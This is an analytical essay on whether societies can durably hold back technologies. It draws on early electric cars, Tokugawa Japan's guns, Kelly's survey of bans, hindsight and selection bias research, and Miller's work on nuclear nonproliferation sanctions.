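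Rhodes (2014), in *Car Wars*, reports that the 1900 census recorded American manufacturers building 1,681 steam cars, 1,575 electric cars and only 936 petrol cars. But the electric cars had bad batteries. One company planned 12,000 electric taxis and put only about 2,000 into service, with batteries that weighed a ton and had to come out after every trip. In 1901 Thomas Edison announced that he was close to a much better battery. The historian David Kirsch thinks that many people then put off buying an electric car, or bought a petrol one in the meantime. Edison's battery reached the market in 1909 but was not a breakthrough, and by then Ford was selling the Model T. Progress remained slow for a long time. An electrochemist cited by Eisler (2017), in *Materials Science, Instrument Knowledge, and the Power Source Renaissance*, estimated that batteries took two centuries to increase their energy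 density fivefold.

The order of events also counts against masculinity as the original cause. A trade journal reported in September 1902 that petrol cars had taken the lead. Companies began selling electric cars to women as "sitting rooms on wheels" in the 1910s, the economic historian Josef Taalbi told RNZ's *How the electric car almost became the norm* (2025). Buyers had come to see the cars' range and speed as limitations, and the companies assumed that women needed to travel less. The image may have put men off and added to the electric car's troubles, but petrol cars were already ahead by then.

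Maas's argument is stronger on touring. Most early buyers were rich men, and Rhodes writes that driving in the countryside mattered far more to them than short trips in the city. This taste hurt electric cars only because their batteries couldn't satisfy it, so the two explanations are less opposed than they first appear.

A third explanation is that electric cars had nowhere to charge. Taalbi and Nielsen's *The role of energy infrastructure in shaping early adoption of electric and gasoline cars* (2021) uses data on more than 36,000 American car models to estimate why manufacturers chose one technology over another. It concludes that electric cars would have prevailed, especially in large cities, if the electricity grid had spread 15 or 20 years earlier. Bakker's *Infrastructure killed the electric car* (2021) puts their estimate for the 20-year case at a market share of 68–79%. Taalbi and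 Nielsen also dispute that electric cars were inferior, writing in Scientific American's *The New Deal Came Too Late for Electric Vehicles* that the cars cost more but were not expensive for their performance, and that they averaged about 90 miles on a charge in the 1910s.

That range dates from after petrol cars had taken over, and Rhodes gives a lower figure of 40 to 60 miles on good, flat roads. A wider grid would also have done little for cross-country drivers, because batteries took many hours to recharge. Taalbi and Nielsen themselves think the most plausible alternative was a divided market, with electric cars in the cities and petrol cars for touring and the countryside. An earlier grid could probably have kept electric cars in use in cities, but they would have needed a much better battery to become the standard car everywhere.

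### How lack of use prevents progress

According to Taalbi, manufacturers stopped developing the electric car's battery once petrol cars were ahead. Low sales gave them less reason to improve it, and the lack of improvement kept sales low. Deliberately keeping a technology out of use can start the same cycle. A technology may therefore be too expensive or too crude today because of earlier restraint, which is the best reply to the view that most apparent restraint is stalled development.

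Korzekwa makes this argument for AI Impacts. The cost of a product tends to fall by a constant fraction each time the total number ever made doubles. If that fraction is *r*, then after *d* doublings the cost is (1 − *r*)^*d* times the starting cost. Lithium-ion batteries are a well-measured example. *Re-examining rates of lithium-ion battery technology improvement and cost decline* reports that their real price per unit of energy capacity has fallen by about 97% since 1991, and that between 1992 and 2016 it fell by about 20% with each doubling of the cumulative market.

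Suppose opponents limit some other product to three doublings over a period in which it would have had ten. If each doubling cuts its cost by 20%, the cost falls to 51% of the original instead of 11%, leaving the product nearly five times as expensive as it would have been. An economist who looked only at the final price would conclude that the product had failed in the market.

Stalled development also makes a technology easier to keep out of use. Korzekwa notes that an undeveloped technology is less useful and harder to trust, so it has fewer defenders. He thinks this happened to American nuclear power after about 1970, when opposition and regulation left builders with fewer reactors to learn from.

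The size of the effect is uncertain. Lithium-ion prices also fell by about 13% a year, and because sales rose over the same period, it is difficult to separate what manufacturers learned by making batteries from what researchers would have discovered anyway. Lower prices also attract more buyers, so some of the link between sales and cost comes from prices affecting sales. A fivefold difference is therefore closer to an upper estimate than a prediction.

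The reply also depends on restraint having come before poor sales. If a product was already failing to sell when its opponents organised, their opposition can't explain much of its high price. The reply is strongest for goods made in large numbers. The nuclear-powered bomber had one possible customer, who would have bought a small fleet at most, so sales would not have made it cheap.

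## The view that competition turns restraint into delay

On a third view, people sometimes turn down useful technologies but cannot do so permanently. A group that declines a technology falls behind a rival that uses it, and must eventually adopt it too or lose to the rival. The political scientist Allan Dafoe developed a version of this argument in his doctoral thesis. Historians who dislike the idea that technology drives history say that it merely opens a door and doesn't force anyone to do anything. Dafoe replied, in an interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through".

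### Levels of selection

Dafoe describes several levels of selection, with the higher ones limiting what can survive at the lower ones. At the bottom are people's psychology and local decisions, and above those is their culture. Two people can build whatever they like in a workshop, but it will spread only if they have money and other groups don't oppose it too strongly. Whole ways of living compete for resources, and a neighbour may attack even after centuries of peace. At the top is the natural environment, which can ruin a society that has beaten all its rivals.

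He uses these levels to explain why scholars disagree. Those who study the particular people and decisions behind inventions tend to conclude that people chose the outcome, while those who study centuries tend to find technology moving in a direction that nobody chose. Dafoe thinks both can be right at their own scale. Wars are rare in any one decade but common over several centuries, so a historian who follows an engineering team for five years will probably not see one. He compares the long-run scholars to someone who notices that the tides follow the Moon before anyone can explain why. Scientists who study wind and thrown stones would be wrong to dismiss that pattern because it had no known mechanism. Dafoe proposes competition as the mechanism behind the long-run patterns in technology.

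Much of this pressure works through anticipation, which makes it hard to observe. A government may reform its army to avoid losing a war, just as engineers test a wing in a wind tunnel to avoid a crash. Dafoe admits that a critic could attribute the same reform to an ideology of military greatness. He also says that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era, though the fear of losing ground to an adversary still moves politicians. His argument applies best to weapons and competing commercial products. It applies poorly to something like reflecting sunlight, where a country that holds back may share the benefits if another goes ahead.

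### Completion and postponement

In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) makes a broader claim that doesn't depend on rivalry. His "technological completion conjecture" is that if scientific and technological work does not effectively stop, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He argues that neglecting a capability only delays it, because progress elsewhere will either provide it indirectly or improve instruments and understanding until "even a tiny effort" is enough.

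The conjecture could be false in two ways. A capability might be physically possible but so difficult that no amount of work would reach it. Or people might be able to develop it but never do so even though research continued, for example because of permanent restraint. Bostrom doesn't claim to have ruled out either, and he leaves open the order in which capabilities arrive and whether anyone uses them. The conjecture also has no deadline, so it is compatible with a pause of 50 or 500 years and is little help in judging whether a ban will outlast one's own lifetime.

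For *The Futility of Prohibition*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly looked for every large-scale ban on a technology in the past 1,000 years, counting only official bans by a nation, culture or religious group. He found about 40. A handful lasted a century or more, including bans on guns in Japan (one century), exploration ships in Ming China (three) and silk reeling in Italy (two). In general, bans lasted little longer than it takes an accepted technology to become obsolete, and later bans were shorter. Kelly concludes that bans are "in effect postponements", because a technology banned in one place will thrive in another.

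His chart of durations includes only bans that have ended, which makes recent ones look short. Suppose that in every era a ban was equally likely to last any length of time up to 200 years. On a chart drawn in 2010, bans from 1800 would average about 100 years. Bans from 1950 would appear only if they had ended within 60 years, so they would average about 30. The chart would show a steep decline even though bans were just as likely to last as before. Faster technological change may well have shortened bans too, but the chart can't show by how much.

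Kelly's count also leaves out informal restraint, such as the journals' taboo on geoengineering, which Heninger includes among his 50-year pauses. Many of the earlier bans had economic motives. France banned the manufacture of machine-made cotton cloth because it hurt household businesses, which is closer to trade protection than to a decision about risks or ethics.

### How many guns Japan kept

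Dafoe's main historical example, Japan's turn away from guns, is also on Kelly's list. Portuguese guns reached Japan in 1543, during a long period of civil war, and smiths were copying them within two years. By the 1590s about 30% of Japanese troops were in firearm units. The Tokugawa family won the wars and ruled as shoguns, or military rulers, from 1603 to 1867. In Dafoe's account, their government brought the gunsmiths together and paid them not to make guns, until the country forgot how. The restraint lasted roughly 200 years. In 1853, Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with American steamships, demonstrated his cannon and said he would return with more ships. After about 15 years of upheaval, a new government set out to learn everything it could about Western industry. Dafoe's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, added that the sea had protected Japan, and that a country on the Asian steppe would have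 been far less free to fall behind.

In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College, popularized the argument that the Japanese stopped using guns for more than 200 years after 1637 and became almost entirely gun-free. Enomoto (2018), in *Giving Up the Gun?*, suggests that the book may have appealed to people who dreamed of a world without nuclear weapons. She reports that Japanese historians reject Perrin's argument because neither the facts nor the archives support it.

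Archival records show that villagers owned many guns. In major parts of the Kumamoto domain, one of the territories that lords governed under the shogun, villagers had 1,630 guns in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641. On Shiiba mountain, 955 households had 436 hunting guns in 1745 and 586 by 1836. Villagers often had more guns than the warriors did. Enomoto writes that villagers in the Matsumoto domain had more than 1,000 guns in 1687, while the domain's warriors had 200.

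Galindo García (2026), in *Tools and regalia*, cites an estimate of 150,000–200,000 guns in circulation nationwide, most of them left over from the civil wars. The estimate starts from the number of samurai, so it could easily miss guns in the villages. Officials found about 15,000 in the Kishū domain alone. But these surveys were also a means of control. In what appears to be the same Matsumoto survey that Enomoto cites, officials counted 1,040 guns and confiscated 500.

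Of the 540 guns that Matsumoto's villagers kept, 439 were for scaring animals away from crops, 87 were for hunting and only 14 were for self-defence. Galindo García agrees with the historian David Howell that villagers regarded guns mainly as farm tools. Farmers borrowed them from their lord under licence, and the village monitored their use. Enomoto describes one man who asked to keep his gun for another year. The village thought he had selfish tendencies and gave the gun to someone more trustworthy.

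People also largely avoided shooting each other. Villagers took guns to protests but fired them as signals, and lords rarely used them against protesters. Fear was part of the reason, as an order of 1610 threatened to kill everyone in any village that used guns, bows or spears in a dispute over land or water. Enomoto thinks lords were also afraid of losing their legitimacy. This is probably the best evidence of restraint in the Japanese case, but people were restrained only in using guns against each other, and they went on making and owning them.

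In *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 1)*, the blogger lupusyonderboy objects that historians showed Perrin was wrong about the causes and then jumped to saying that Japan never abandoned guns. The blogger claims no expertise, and the gun counts are direct evidence that people kept their guns. The objection is stronger if "abandoned" means that Japan stopped developing guns for war, because improvement did slow greatly.

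### Why the guns barely improved

In 1607 the shogunate tried to confine gunmaking to the town of Nagahama. Dafoe is right that it later paid the smiths there whether or not they made guns, but they didn't forget their trade. At Sakai, another gunmaking centre, output rose from about 290 guns a year in the 1620s to 2,500 in the 1660s, a generation after the Japanese had supposedly given guns up. By about 1700 it had fallen to 500 a year or fewer. Galindo García says production also fell at Nagahama, from 387 guns in 1625–1673 to 284 in 1706–1714. But the second period is much shorter, and on those figures the yearly rate rose from about 8 to about 32.

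The timing of the decline in gunmaking at Sakai fits regulation better than peace. Engelsberg Ideas' *Inventing the Samurai* says that the production of arms and armour declined after the last major battle of the period, the Shimabara Rebellion of 1637–38, but production at Sakai kept growing for decades after the rebellion. According to Galindo García, the two steepest falls came in the early 1670s and around 1700, after new restrictions on village guns. Regulation therefore probably reduced the number of guns, though decades of heavy production may also have met much of the demand, since guns last a long time.

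Peace does better at explaining why the guns changed so little. Japanese gunsmiths mostly went on making matchlocks, which use a burning cord to fire. Flintlocks, which make their own spark, were known in Japan from 1643, and a Dutch captain gave one to the shogun in 1721, but they never spread. Farmers who used guns to scare boar didn't need better ones, and warriors wanted finer decoration for the guns they used in ceremonies and processions. Smiths in Kunitomo, the gunmaking district of Nagahama, did make barrels lighter and start using screws in their locks, according to *Gun Manufacturing Around Japan*, a text from MLIT, the ministry responsible for tourism.

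Regulation must have discouraged innovation as well. Kunitomo's smiths couldn't take private orders until 1731, and Sakai's couldn't until 1746. Villagers who couldn't get a legal gun bought illegal ones, so the rules were blocking demand, though mostly for more guns of the same kind. The lord of Sendai secretly sent craftspeople to Kunitomo to learn the trade, then set up a hidden gun works that operated until the nineteenth century. His smiths didn't need the shogun's permission but lived in the same peace as everyone else, so their guns offer a possible test. If those guns were no more advanced than Kunitomo's, the lack of war was probably a greater obstacle than regulation.

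Peace and regulation are hard to separate because the shogunate used regulation to keep the peace. It limited the lords' access to guns, made them pay for regular journeys to the capital, and kept their wives and heirs there as hostages. These measures left the lords less able to start a war and reduced everyone's need for better weapons. MLIT's *Guns as Status Symbols* notes that the shogunate also kept guns for itself, so it had not given them up. On this evidence, progress seems to have stalled mostly because demand was weak, and the shogunate's attempt to protect its own power made the stall worse.

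### What is left of the example

If the critics are right, both sides have relied on a case that doesn't support them. Believers in restraint can't cite Japan as a society that renounced an effective weapon for two centuries, and believers in competition can't argue that Perry's ships ended that restraint.

Perry's visit still supports part of Dafoe's argument, because a stronger outsider did push Japan to rearm. Some Japanese had seen the danger earlier. In 1825 the scholar Aizawa Seishisai argued that Japan could resist foreign influence only by adopting foreign weapons, and in 1842 Sakuma Shōzan criticised the capital's coastal defences. This fits Dafoe's idea that people respond to competition before it arrives, though the shogunate did too little in time. But Japan would probably still have lacked steamships in 1853 if it had never restricted guns. China had no similar reputation for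 giving up guns, and British warships had defeated it a decade earlier. Japan had fallen behind mainly because Europe and America had industrialised, and its old gun laws can explain only a small part of the gap.

A defender of the competition view could drop the story of the forgotten guns and still use Japan as an example. They could argue that Japan didn't need better weapons while the shogun's rivals were weak, but did once foreign rivals appeared. This version fits the evidence better than Perrin's. However, it uses competition to explain both the long stagnation and the sudden change, so it no longer shows a society that chose restraint and then had to abandon it.

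### When delay is enough

Even if competition eventually ends every restraint, the delay may already have achieved what people wanted. Someone who wanted fewer guns in Japan in 1640 would hardly have considered the policy a failure because the country rearmed in 1853. Kelly grants that some people, such as the Amish, find delay useful enough, and that others hope for a better replacement in the meantime. He thinks a ban fails when it aims to eliminate something immoral for good.

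The value of a delay depends on the kind of harm. If a technology would do similar damage every year, holding it back for thirty years prevents thirty years of damage, even if it then arrives. If the danger is a single catastrophe, waiting helps much less unless people use the time to make the catastrophe less likely or less severe. They could develop a safeguard first, as in Dafoe's example of the seat belt, which engineers could in principle have invented before the car. Bostrom's conjecture allows for this, since it leaves the order of inventions open. But Dafoe doubts that people can often use that freedom, because they would have to find two workable paths and foresee the consequences of each well enough to choose the better one.

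Delay can also put a group at a disadvantage if it waits alone, since its rivals may be much stronger by the time the delay ends. The disadvantage is smaller if the rivals wait too. Dafoe's mechanism starts when one group adopts the technology and gains an advantage, so it doesn't explain why an agreement would have to break down if every rival kept to it.

### Evidence against the competition view

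The competition view is hard to refute unless its defenders say in advance roughly how long a group could hold out. The strongest counterexample would then be a group that declined a clearly advantageous technology well past that limit, while a rival was already using it, without losing land, wealth or independence.

Most states have lived without nuclear weapons for about eighty years while others had them, and most have kept their independence. This may be a counterexample to the view that competition turns restraint into delay. But some of those states had nuclear-armed allies, and if Hymans is right that the bomb is useless for almost every military purpose, competition gave the others little reason to build one. Defenders of the view can fairly make this reply only if they judge a weapon's advantage independently of the outcome, for instance from what military planners asked for at the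 time. Otherwise they could dismiss any weapon a country safely declined as not much use.

Comparisons across many societies would be more informative than another single story. If Dafoe is right, groups with powerful neighbours should adopt useful weapons sooner than groups protected by sea or mountains. Finding that exposure to rivals made no difference would count heavily against him. Testing Kelly's claim requires a count that includes bans still in force. A researcher could record how many of the bans that began in a given period survived for 25, 50 and 100 years. If many of the survivors covered technologies that neighbouring countries were using profitably, it would be much harder to argue that competition soon weakens restraint.

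## How selection and hindsight distort the record

The three views of restraint often rest on the same evidence, and Heninger's research supports two of them. They disagree on four points, the first of which is which way the historical record is biased. Maas thinks it leaves out many decisions to hold back. People who attribute most absences to stalled development think lists like his credit opponents with failures they didn't cause. On the competition view, the lists also include many cases of restraint that haven't ended yet.

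The views also differ on whether the missing technologies would have gone ahead if nobody had held them back. Grace and Maas think many would have. On the stall view, most would have failed or found no buyers. Bostrom conjectures that people will eventually obtain every important capability, as long as research continues.

How long restraint lasts is just as disputed. Heninger counts pauses of about 50 years, while Kelly found that most bans lasted little longer than a technology's normal life. Heninger also describes plateaus, which show that a technology can go decades without advancing even when nobody is restraining it.

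Finally, they disagree about whether people can repeat past successes on purpose. Grace thinks this is easier than most people assume. But if the successes were only stalls, there is no restraint to repeat, and if rivals always pressure a group into giving up restraint eventually, repeating it only delays the technology.

The direction of the bias has to be addressed first, because the other three disputes depend on which cases belong in the record. Errors enter the record both from knowing how events turned out and from how cases come to be included.

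### Fischhoff's experiments

Hindsight bias is the tendency of people who know an outcome to judge it more predictable than it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff introduced a way of measuring it in a 1975 paper, which a medical journal reprinted in 2003 as *Hindsight ≠ foresight*. Several hundred students in Israel read accounts of about 150 words describing events they were unlikely to know about. The accounts covered a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967, and two patients in psychotherapy.

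Each account came with four possible outcomes. One group of students did not learn how the event ended. Four other groups each read an extra sentence that presented a different outcome as the true one, so three of those groups read a false ending. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the facts in the account.

English-speaking students who had read no ending gave the British a 34% chance of winning the war, while those who had read that the British won gave them a 57% chance. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, and in every one, students rated an outcome as more likely after reading that it had happened. The average rise was 10.8 percentage points, which roughly doubled the odds. The odds rose most for outcomes that had seemed unlikely.

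The ending also changed which facts seemed important. One sentence in the passage said that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who had read that the British won rated its relevance at 5.8 on a seven-point scale, while those who had read that the Gurkhas won rated it at 4.1.

In a second experiment, Fischhoff told 80 students to answer as they would have if they hadn't known the ending. This barely helped, since the average difference was still 9.2 points. In a third, 94 students guessed how other students who didn't know the ending had answered. Reading an ending raised their guesses by 8.7 points.

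Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the probability of various outcomes of President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. Afterwards, the students remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to the events they believed had happened. This is a problem for historians of technology, who often rely on memoirs and interviews. An engineer who recalls always knowing that a project would fail may be sincere but mistaken.

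### How strong the bias is

Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one success and two failures. In the successful study, Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. One of the failures was *Hindsight Bias*, a preregistered replication in which Seda and colleagues (2025) tried the same experiment with 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference. The effect across all their comparisons was 0.12. Both failures combined the replication with research on depression, so they may not be fully independent.

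*The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) pooled 122 studies and found a small overall effect, a correlation of 0.17, equivalent to about 0.35 standard deviations. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) pooled 95 studies and found an effect of 0.39 standard deviations. It also found larger effects for almanac questions, such as the distance between two cities, than for real events and case histories, so a historian judging a real technology probably shows less bias than these averages suggest.

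A bias of this size is unlikely to make a hopeless technology look promising, or the reverse, but it can change the judgment in a close case. The nuclear-powered bomber was a close case in 1959, when the AEC's scientific advisers were much more hopeful about it than Herbert York at the Pentagon. Readers who know that it never flew on nuclear power will tend to find York more convincing, though officials at the time had both opinions. Fischhoff quotes Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian of the attack on Pearl Harbor, who wrote that after the event "a signal is always crystal clear".

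### Errors in both directions

Hindsight can make restraint look either rarer or more common than it was. When a technology never appears, its failure can seem inevitable. Its opponents then seem to have made no difference, so people undercount restraint.

*Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes's argument that people accept that future events will have many tangled causes, but trace a past outcome to a few causes or just one, and neglect chance. Roese and Vohs add that the better the story, the greater the bias. A public campaign against a machine makes a better story than a weak battery or eight changes of plan, so the campaign may get the credit for stopping it. Perrin's tale of warriors who gave up the gun probably benefited from this bias too.

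Some changes of mind after the event are reasonable. Fischhoff points out that someone who has seen several similar wars may properly learn from how another one ended. Similarly, 60 years without a working machine are good evidence that it is hard to build, if engineers kept trying. But if opponents stopped the work in the fifth year, the next 55 years provide very little evidence of how hard it was. A historian therefore can't use a technology's absence to show that it was unworkable without first finding out whether anyone held it back.

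Fischhoff's *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) reports that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, and Guilbault and colleagues found no smaller effects in studies that tried to reduce it. Roese and Vohs are more hopeful about asking people to think of other explanations for the outcome. Fischhoff thinks it might help to reconstruct how things looked beforehand. For a technology, this means giving most weight to what engineers, buyers and officials wrote before they knew how it would turn out. Kahn and Wiener's 1967 forecasts are useful because they were also written before the outcomes were known.

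### Studying only the successes

Selection bias arises when the way cases enter a sample is related to the outcome under study. A list of technologies that never arrived is an extreme example, since each was chosen solely for its outcome. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (1990), the political scientist Barbara Geddes showed how badly such a sample can mislead.

Her clearest example concerns economic growth. Scholars who wanted to know why some developing countries had grown so fast usually studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. All five governments had kept tight control over workers and unions, so many of these scholars concluded that repressing labour helps an economy grow. But they hadn't checked whether governments in slow-growing countries repressed labour just as much.

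Geddes tested the theory by scoring labour repression in developing countries and comparing the scores with growth in income per person between 1960 and 1982. The scores ran from 1, where unions were free and strikes fairly common, to 4, where the government banned or fully controlled unions or where violence against workers was very severe. Within East Asia, where growth was unusually fast, differences in repression accounted for 56% of the variation in growth. Across the developing world, they accounted for 7%, and the countries with more repression grew slightly more slowly. The five favourite cases could never have supported the theory, though Geddes doesn't claim to have refuted it, since some other difference between the countries could be hiding a real effect.

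To find out what effect warnings have on technologies, a researcher has to include those that went ahead despite them. Opponents of geoengineering, challenge trials and nuclear power all warned of serious risks, and someone who studied only such cases of successful restraint could wrongly conclude that warnings stop technologies. Critics also gave grave warnings about in vitro fertilisation, which produced its first baby in 1978 and is now routine.

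Even a complete list of surviving cases can mislead if others disappeared before anyone compiled it. Geddes imagines that, in the sixteenth century, stronger states conquered every state that failed to adopt some military innovation. A scholar studying all eighteenth-century states would find the innovation everywhere and couldn't tell how much it had mattered. Dafoe's theory predicts losses like these, so a defender of the competition view could argue that the historical record omits many societies that turned down a useful weapon and suffered for it, which would make restraint look safer than it was. This argument is weaker for the period since 1945, when conquest has rarely eliminated a state.

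Collier and Mahoney's *Insights and Pitfalls* (1996) observes that debates over selection bias sometimes get bogged down in disputes about how to define the outcome and which cases make a fair comparison. Both problems arise with restraint. If the outcome is that a technology is absent, every stalled technology is a positive case. If the outcome is that opponents stopped it, a technology that stalled for other reasons isn't a positive case, but it isn't obviously a negative case either.

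### Which failures count

Political scientists have faced the same puzzle in studying revolutions. To explain why revolutions happen, they need to look at places where none happened, but there are millions of those. Canada had no revolution in 1890, and few scholars would think they could learn much from that. In *The Possibility Principle*, Mahoney and Goertz (2004) propose including a negative case only if the outcome was possible there.

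Opponents can stop a technology only if it would otherwise have gone ahead. No campaign could have stopped the perpetual motion machine, for example, because the machine could never have worked. Technologies that stalled on their own therefore do not count as cases of restraint. A fair test of how often opposition works would take all the viable technologies that met opposition, including those that went ahead, and measure the share that opponents stopped.

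Possibility is a matter of degree, so researchers still have to decide how promising a technology must have been to include it in the sample. They should base that decision on evidence that predates the outcome. Otherwise, they will tend to judge that whatever failed was never possible, and will leave out some of the best cases of restraint.

### Two hundred technologies

Counting technologies that would have stalled anyway can make restraint look more successful than it was. Suppose opponents campaign against 200 technologies, of which 100 are viable and 100 would stall without any opposition. The opponents stop 30 of the viable ones, and the other 70 go ahead, so 130 of the 200 are eventually absent. Anyone who credits the opponents with every absence will calculate a success rate of 65%. But the opponents caused only 23% of the absences, and they stopped 30% of the viable technologies.

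Now suppose that only 50 of the 200 were viable, and that the opponents again stopped 30% of them, or 15. This time 165 technologies are absent, so the apparent success rate rises to 82.5%, though restraint caused just 9% of the absences. The opponents seem more effective than before only because more of the technologies they opposed were going to fail anyway.

If *v* is the share of opposed technologies that are viable, and *s* is the share of viable ones that opponents stop, the apparent success rate is 1 − *v*(1 − *s*). When half the technologies are viable, opponents who never stop anything still seem to succeed half the time.

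It is just as easy to underestimate restraint. Suppose that in the first version, a standing norm also deterred anyone from proposing another 50 viable technologies. Nobody campaigned against these, so they aren't among the 200, and the apparent success rate is still 65%. Restraint has now stopped 80 of 150 viable technologies, or 53%, but a careful researcher who removed all the stalls and counted only the open campaigns would report 30%.

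| | 100 viable | 50 viable | 100 viable, plus 50 deterred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed technologies that are absent | 130 of 200 | 165 of 200 | 130 of 200 |
| Apparent success rate | 65% | 82.5% | 65% |
| Share of all absences that restraint caused | 23% | 9% | 44% |
| Share of viable technologies that restraint stopped | 30% | 30% | 53% |

These sums assume that the researcher knows which technologies were viable, and a fairly small number of mistakes can change the result considerably. The 70 that went ahead obviously were viable, so any mistakes will be about the ones that didn't. Suppose that in the first version, a historian wrongly dismisses 10 of the 30 stopped technologies as unworkable. The share stopped then falls from 30% to 22% (20 of 90). If the historian instead mistakes 20 of the 100 stalls for viable technologies, the share rises to 42% (50 of 120), nearly double the lower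 estimate.

Nobody has real figures to replace the invented ones. The many failed forecasts in Kahn and Wiener's book suggest that stalls are common, and Maas's argument about faint records suggests that the deterred group could be large. But anyone can make restraint look common by imagining enough technologies that nobody proposed. To take the deterred group seriously, one needs a way to detect it without a list of its members.

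### The bomb programmes that never started

Nuclear weapons are an unusual case because scholars can list all the countries that might have started a weapons programme and know fairly well which ones did. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller, 2014) uses this record to argue that American sanctions rarely stopped a programme already under way but deterred other countries from starting one.

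In the 1970s Congress passed laws that committed the United States to punishing states that sought the bomb. Miller argues that from then on, leaders could consider the punishment before starting a weapons program. Leaders whose countries relied heavily on the United States had a lot to lose, so they tended not to start one. Those who did mostly ran isolated regimes with little to lose, which is why sanctions usually failed against them.

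Once a nuclear weapons programme had begun, sanctions succeeded in three of 22 cases, about 14%, according to the reviews of Miller's *Stopping the Bomb* (2018) in *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019). Matthew Fuhrmann, one of the reviewers, compares judging sanctions by these cases alone to judging a speeding law only by the drivers who get tickets, without counting those who slow down to avoid one. If the threat of sanctions had kept, say, ten more programmes from starting, the success rate would be 13 out of 32, or 41%.

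Miller can't name every country that the threat deterred, but he can compare groups of countries. Using data from around the world for 1950 to 2000, he measured how much each country depended on the United States, in the book through trade, aid and the presence of American troops. He found that dependent countries became less likely than others to pursue the bomb after 1976, when the threat became credible, as would be expected if the threat worked. In 2019 he added that no country firmly aligned with the United States had begun a weapons programme since the late 1970s, while several others had.

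Miller also compiled a dataset of American sanctions and closely studied South Korea and Taiwan, which both depended on the United States and gave up their nuclear weapons programmes under American pressure. Both had started before Congress passed its sanctions laws, so on Miller's account they hadn't expected to be punished. That would explain why they look like exceptions to the rule that sanctions fail once a programme is under way.

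This design avoids the mistake Geddes describes, because Miller didn't choose countries for having held back. It doesn't rule out every other explanation. For example, a country with American troops on its soil may feel safe and see less need for its own bomb. But American protection was also available before 1976, so it doesn't easily explain why dependence began to matter more afterwards.

The date is more of a problem, because much else changed in the 1970s. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in which most countries have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, came into force in 1970. In the roundtable, Fuhrmann points out that the treaty may have changed the rules for everyone, including countries that hadn't joined, and that comparing the years before and after 1976 can't easily separate this from the effect of the American laws. Miller replies that Libya, Pakistan, South Korea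 and South Africa all started programmes between 1970 and 1976, when the treaty was already in force. This is evidence that the treaty was not enough at first, but it is weaker evidence about later decades because, as Miller accepts, the treaty may have gained influence as more countries joined.

Another reviewer, Julia Macdonald, notes that at about the same time, the main exporters of nuclear technology formed a group to restrict sales. Miller answers that export controls would have hindered everyone, so they can't explain why it was countries close to the United States that stopped starting programmes. This seems right, though controls could still have slowed some other countries' programmes.

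Jayita Sarkar doubts that the threat of American sanctions was as credible as Miller believes. The United States overlooked Pakistan's nuclear programme while it needed Pakistan's help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan, and President Carter waived the rules so that India could keep receiving nuclear fuel. She also argues that the American economy was in relative decline, which left Washington less able to hurt its allies. Miller concedes that enforcement was uneven. He points out that before 1964, Washington rarely threatened sanctions and even considered helping France to get the bomb. The threat of punishment can also deter a leader who isn't certain it will come.

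The largest gap in the evidence is what the leaders were thinking. Macdonald observes that Miller mostly judges whether they believed the threats by whether they complied. But Taiwan's leaders might have believed the threats and carried on because they hoped to keep the work secret. Miller agrees that more documents from these governments would have improved the book, but says few are available. Without them, it is hard to tell a country that considered a bomb and feared sanctions from one that never much wanted a bomb. Hymans attributes most abstention to this lack of interest. Miller's comparison shows that dependent countries behaved differently as a group, but it can't show which of them would otherwise have gone ahead.

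Andrew Coe accepts that the sanctions worked but thinks Miller neglects the Soviet Union. In Coe's view, each superpower agreed to keep its own allies from getting the bomb because the other did the same. If so, the American laws account for only part of the success.

Dropping a bomb programme to keep American aid can count as restraint, even though the president who does it isn't acting on the bomb's risks or ethics. The American officials who made the threat were worried about what would happen if nuclear weapons spread, and they imposed a decision on others, much as a drug regulator does on a company. Miller's work is therefore the best evidence that a large deterred group can exist. But it covers a field where a superpower was willing to punish its friends, so the deterred group may be much smaller for technologies that no government polices so hard.

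### Treaties that screen and treaties that constrain

Most states keep most of the treaties they sign, and supporters of arms control often cite this as good news. Compliance could be high because a treaty constrains its members, making them hold back when they otherwise would not, or because it screens them, attracting states that were going to hold back anyway. The treaty causes restraint among its members only in the first case.

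In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom defined the depth of an agreement as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. A shallow agreement requires little change, so states have little reason to cheat and nobody needs to punish them. In a deep agreement, each state could gain a lot by cheating while the others comply, so states will keep to it only if they expect a punishment large enough to outweigh that gain. Downs and his colleagues therefore suspected that many treaties with excellent compliance and weak enforcement were shallow.

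A treaty's depth is how much it changes what countries would have done without it, so a compliance rate can't measure it. A landlocked country that signs a ban on nuclear submarines will comply perfectly without changing its behavior. But a well-kept treaty isn't necessarily shallow. A deep treaty backed by a convincing threat of punishment would also have high compliance, and there would be no punishment to observe because nobody had cheated.

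In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005), Jana von Stein tried to separate statistically the effect of signing a treaty from the effect of which countries choose to sign. She studied an International Monetary Fund rule under which countries can formally commit not to restrict payments for ordinary foreign transactions, such as imports. Beth Simmons had earlier found that countries that made this commitment were less likely to impose restrictions, and had credited the commitment itself. Von Stein thought that countries might be signing because they already intended to keep payments free. Some of their reasons, such as a government's determination, don't appear in any dataset, so she built a model to estimate how they influenced both signing and later behaviour. After allowing for them, she found that the commitment had little effect of its own.

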